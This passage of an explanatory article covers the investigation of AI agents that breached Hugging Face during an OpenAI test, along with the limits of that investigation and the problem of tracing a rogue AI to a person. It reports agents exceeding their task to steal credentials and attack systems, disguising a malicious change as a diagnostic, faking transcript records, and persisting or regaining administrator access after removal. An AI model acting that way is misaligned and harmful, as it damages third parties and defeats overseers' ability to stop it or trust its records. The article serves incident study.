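| Organising large projects to cheat the test, from July 9 | The coordinator, which had the same task |
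| Finding working credentials, July 10 | A third agent |
| First running commands on Hugging Face's servers, July 11 | A fourth agent, which then helped direct the attack |

The coordinator gave out some work during the attack but did not lead it. Other agents in the same test had started a smaller board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that set up the main board didn't know about it.

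The transcripts sometimes showed whether an agent had copied an idea or thought of it independently. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, came up with the same idea because the main list had grown too long. The next day, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. An investigator who saw only the board would probably have concluded that the other two agents got the idea from the first.

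#### How two companies found they had the same case

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. According to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, days of speculation about an "external AI agent" followed before OpenAI came forward. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in only after contacting Hugging Face about credentials found in its own investigation.

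OpenAI's technical report describes how the two incidents were linked on July 20. In an outside storage account that the agents had used, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because an intruder had taken them. OpenAI took this match only as a sign that the two incidents might be the same. The evidence became much stronger when Hugging Face said that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Someone else could have used the storage account, since its login details had been exposed online, but OpenAI also had records of its agents' actions. Hugging Face could tell from its own records what the intruders had done, and OpenAI's records showed who had started them.

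### Limits of the investigation

#### Restricted scope

OpenAI chose the period and the questions that Wijk and colleagues investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues say it formally began on June 26, but they saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI switched to a fresh package store and the old messages disappeared. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their editing.

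The agreement excluded whether the agents had attacked anyone else, how the behaviour arose in training, and what happened after July 13. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to go further, for example by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs. That could take weeks or months. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader blames OpenAI for the restrictions and calls for the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have.

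The investigators also couldn't run the research model again to see how it behaved under other conditions, because OpenAI had encrypted it and locked it away after the incident. Locking up the weights of a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators still need a controlled way to test it.

#### Missing and altered records

The investigators had a good way to test whether their collection of transcripts was complete. They picked random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. The first collection, about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, did badly on this test. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied every transcript that mentioned the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300. With these, the investigators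 traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had created them and six more only to an agent.

One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. But the test covers only agents that wrote on the main board. An agent that took part in the attack but communicated only through other channels would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts, just as the two-count estimate leaves out copies that neither count can find. The investigators found some communication on other channels and believe it was a small share.

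Some agents had also tampered with the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results the agent had faked. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to spot.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the time. In about 139,000 trials where they knew the true time, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours, which could make a follower look like an originator.

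#### An AI reader that believed the agents

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using roughly $400,000 of free access from OpenAI. The model made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data when preparing a graph. More worryingly, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The first AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other attackers.

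This affects the tree of influence as well as the moral judgements. If an agent called itself a leader, a credulous reader might record it as one, and Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any. A future investigation could use a model from another developer and add a few invented incidents to the transcripts, to check how many the model finds and whether it describes them fairly.

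### Branches that outlast their removal

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before Hugging Face discovered the break-in, and its report shows how a removal can fail. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to an earlier run of the test and to a message board, but the people on duty advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI took the package store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board using a different method.

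The messages on the old board were gone, but OpenAI notes that the research model had been trained while earlier boards were in use. It may have learned the habit then, in which case deleting messages could not have removed it. This is plausible but unproven, since in May other agents had come up with the idea without any such example.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons, including all eleven that the AI reader had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued the attack until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, and another coordinator became prominent that day. Because so many agents stopped at once, the effect of losing the coordinators can't be separated from the effect of losing the other agents that stopped.

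On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. This didn't require the earlier agents' weights or instances to survive. OpenAI then disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family. On July 29, they found one more saved version, which had been producing little traffic.

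A search for the busiest instances would tend to miss a version like that. An investigator would do better to list everything that could restart the family, including saved weights, scheduled jobs, valid keys and files in shared storage, and confirm that each item is gone or locked before the period of silence begins. If the family can take over machines again, as the Toronto worm could, the investigator should also leave a few monitored decoys with the original weakness.

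### From an instance to a person

Even if every test agrees that a seized copy runs on a particular public model, that finding doesn't help an investigator identify who launched it. If 50,000 people have downloaded the model, the finding is equally likely whichever of them was responsible. Descent from weights that a company never released is more informative because it narrows the search to people with access and anyone who may have stolen the file.

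Finding the first machine is a better lead, but its owner may be another victim. Kumar and colleagues note that an attacker can hide by launching a worm through a chain of hijacked computers. The first machines known to have been infected with Stuxnet belonged to organisations that its makers had attacked. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reports that these organisations may have been only a route into a uranium enrichment plant that the attackers couldn't reach directly. To connect the first instance to a person, an investigator needs evidence from outside the family, such as payment records, login histories or the launcher's own files.

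Knowing who launched an AI doesn't show that they intended what followed. OpenAI started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the agents' instructions were to exploit only the specified weakness. Judging OpenAI's responsibility means looking at human decisions that a family tree doesn't record, such as letting the June test continue and running it without the usual safeguards.

Identifying the founder also does little to stop its descendants, which no longer need it. The launcher may help by handing over keys or a list of targets, but someone still has to find and remove each copy. According to Errata Security's reconstruction, the Witty worm reached its fourth generation within a third of a second of release, so switching off the attacker's computer after that would not have stopped it.
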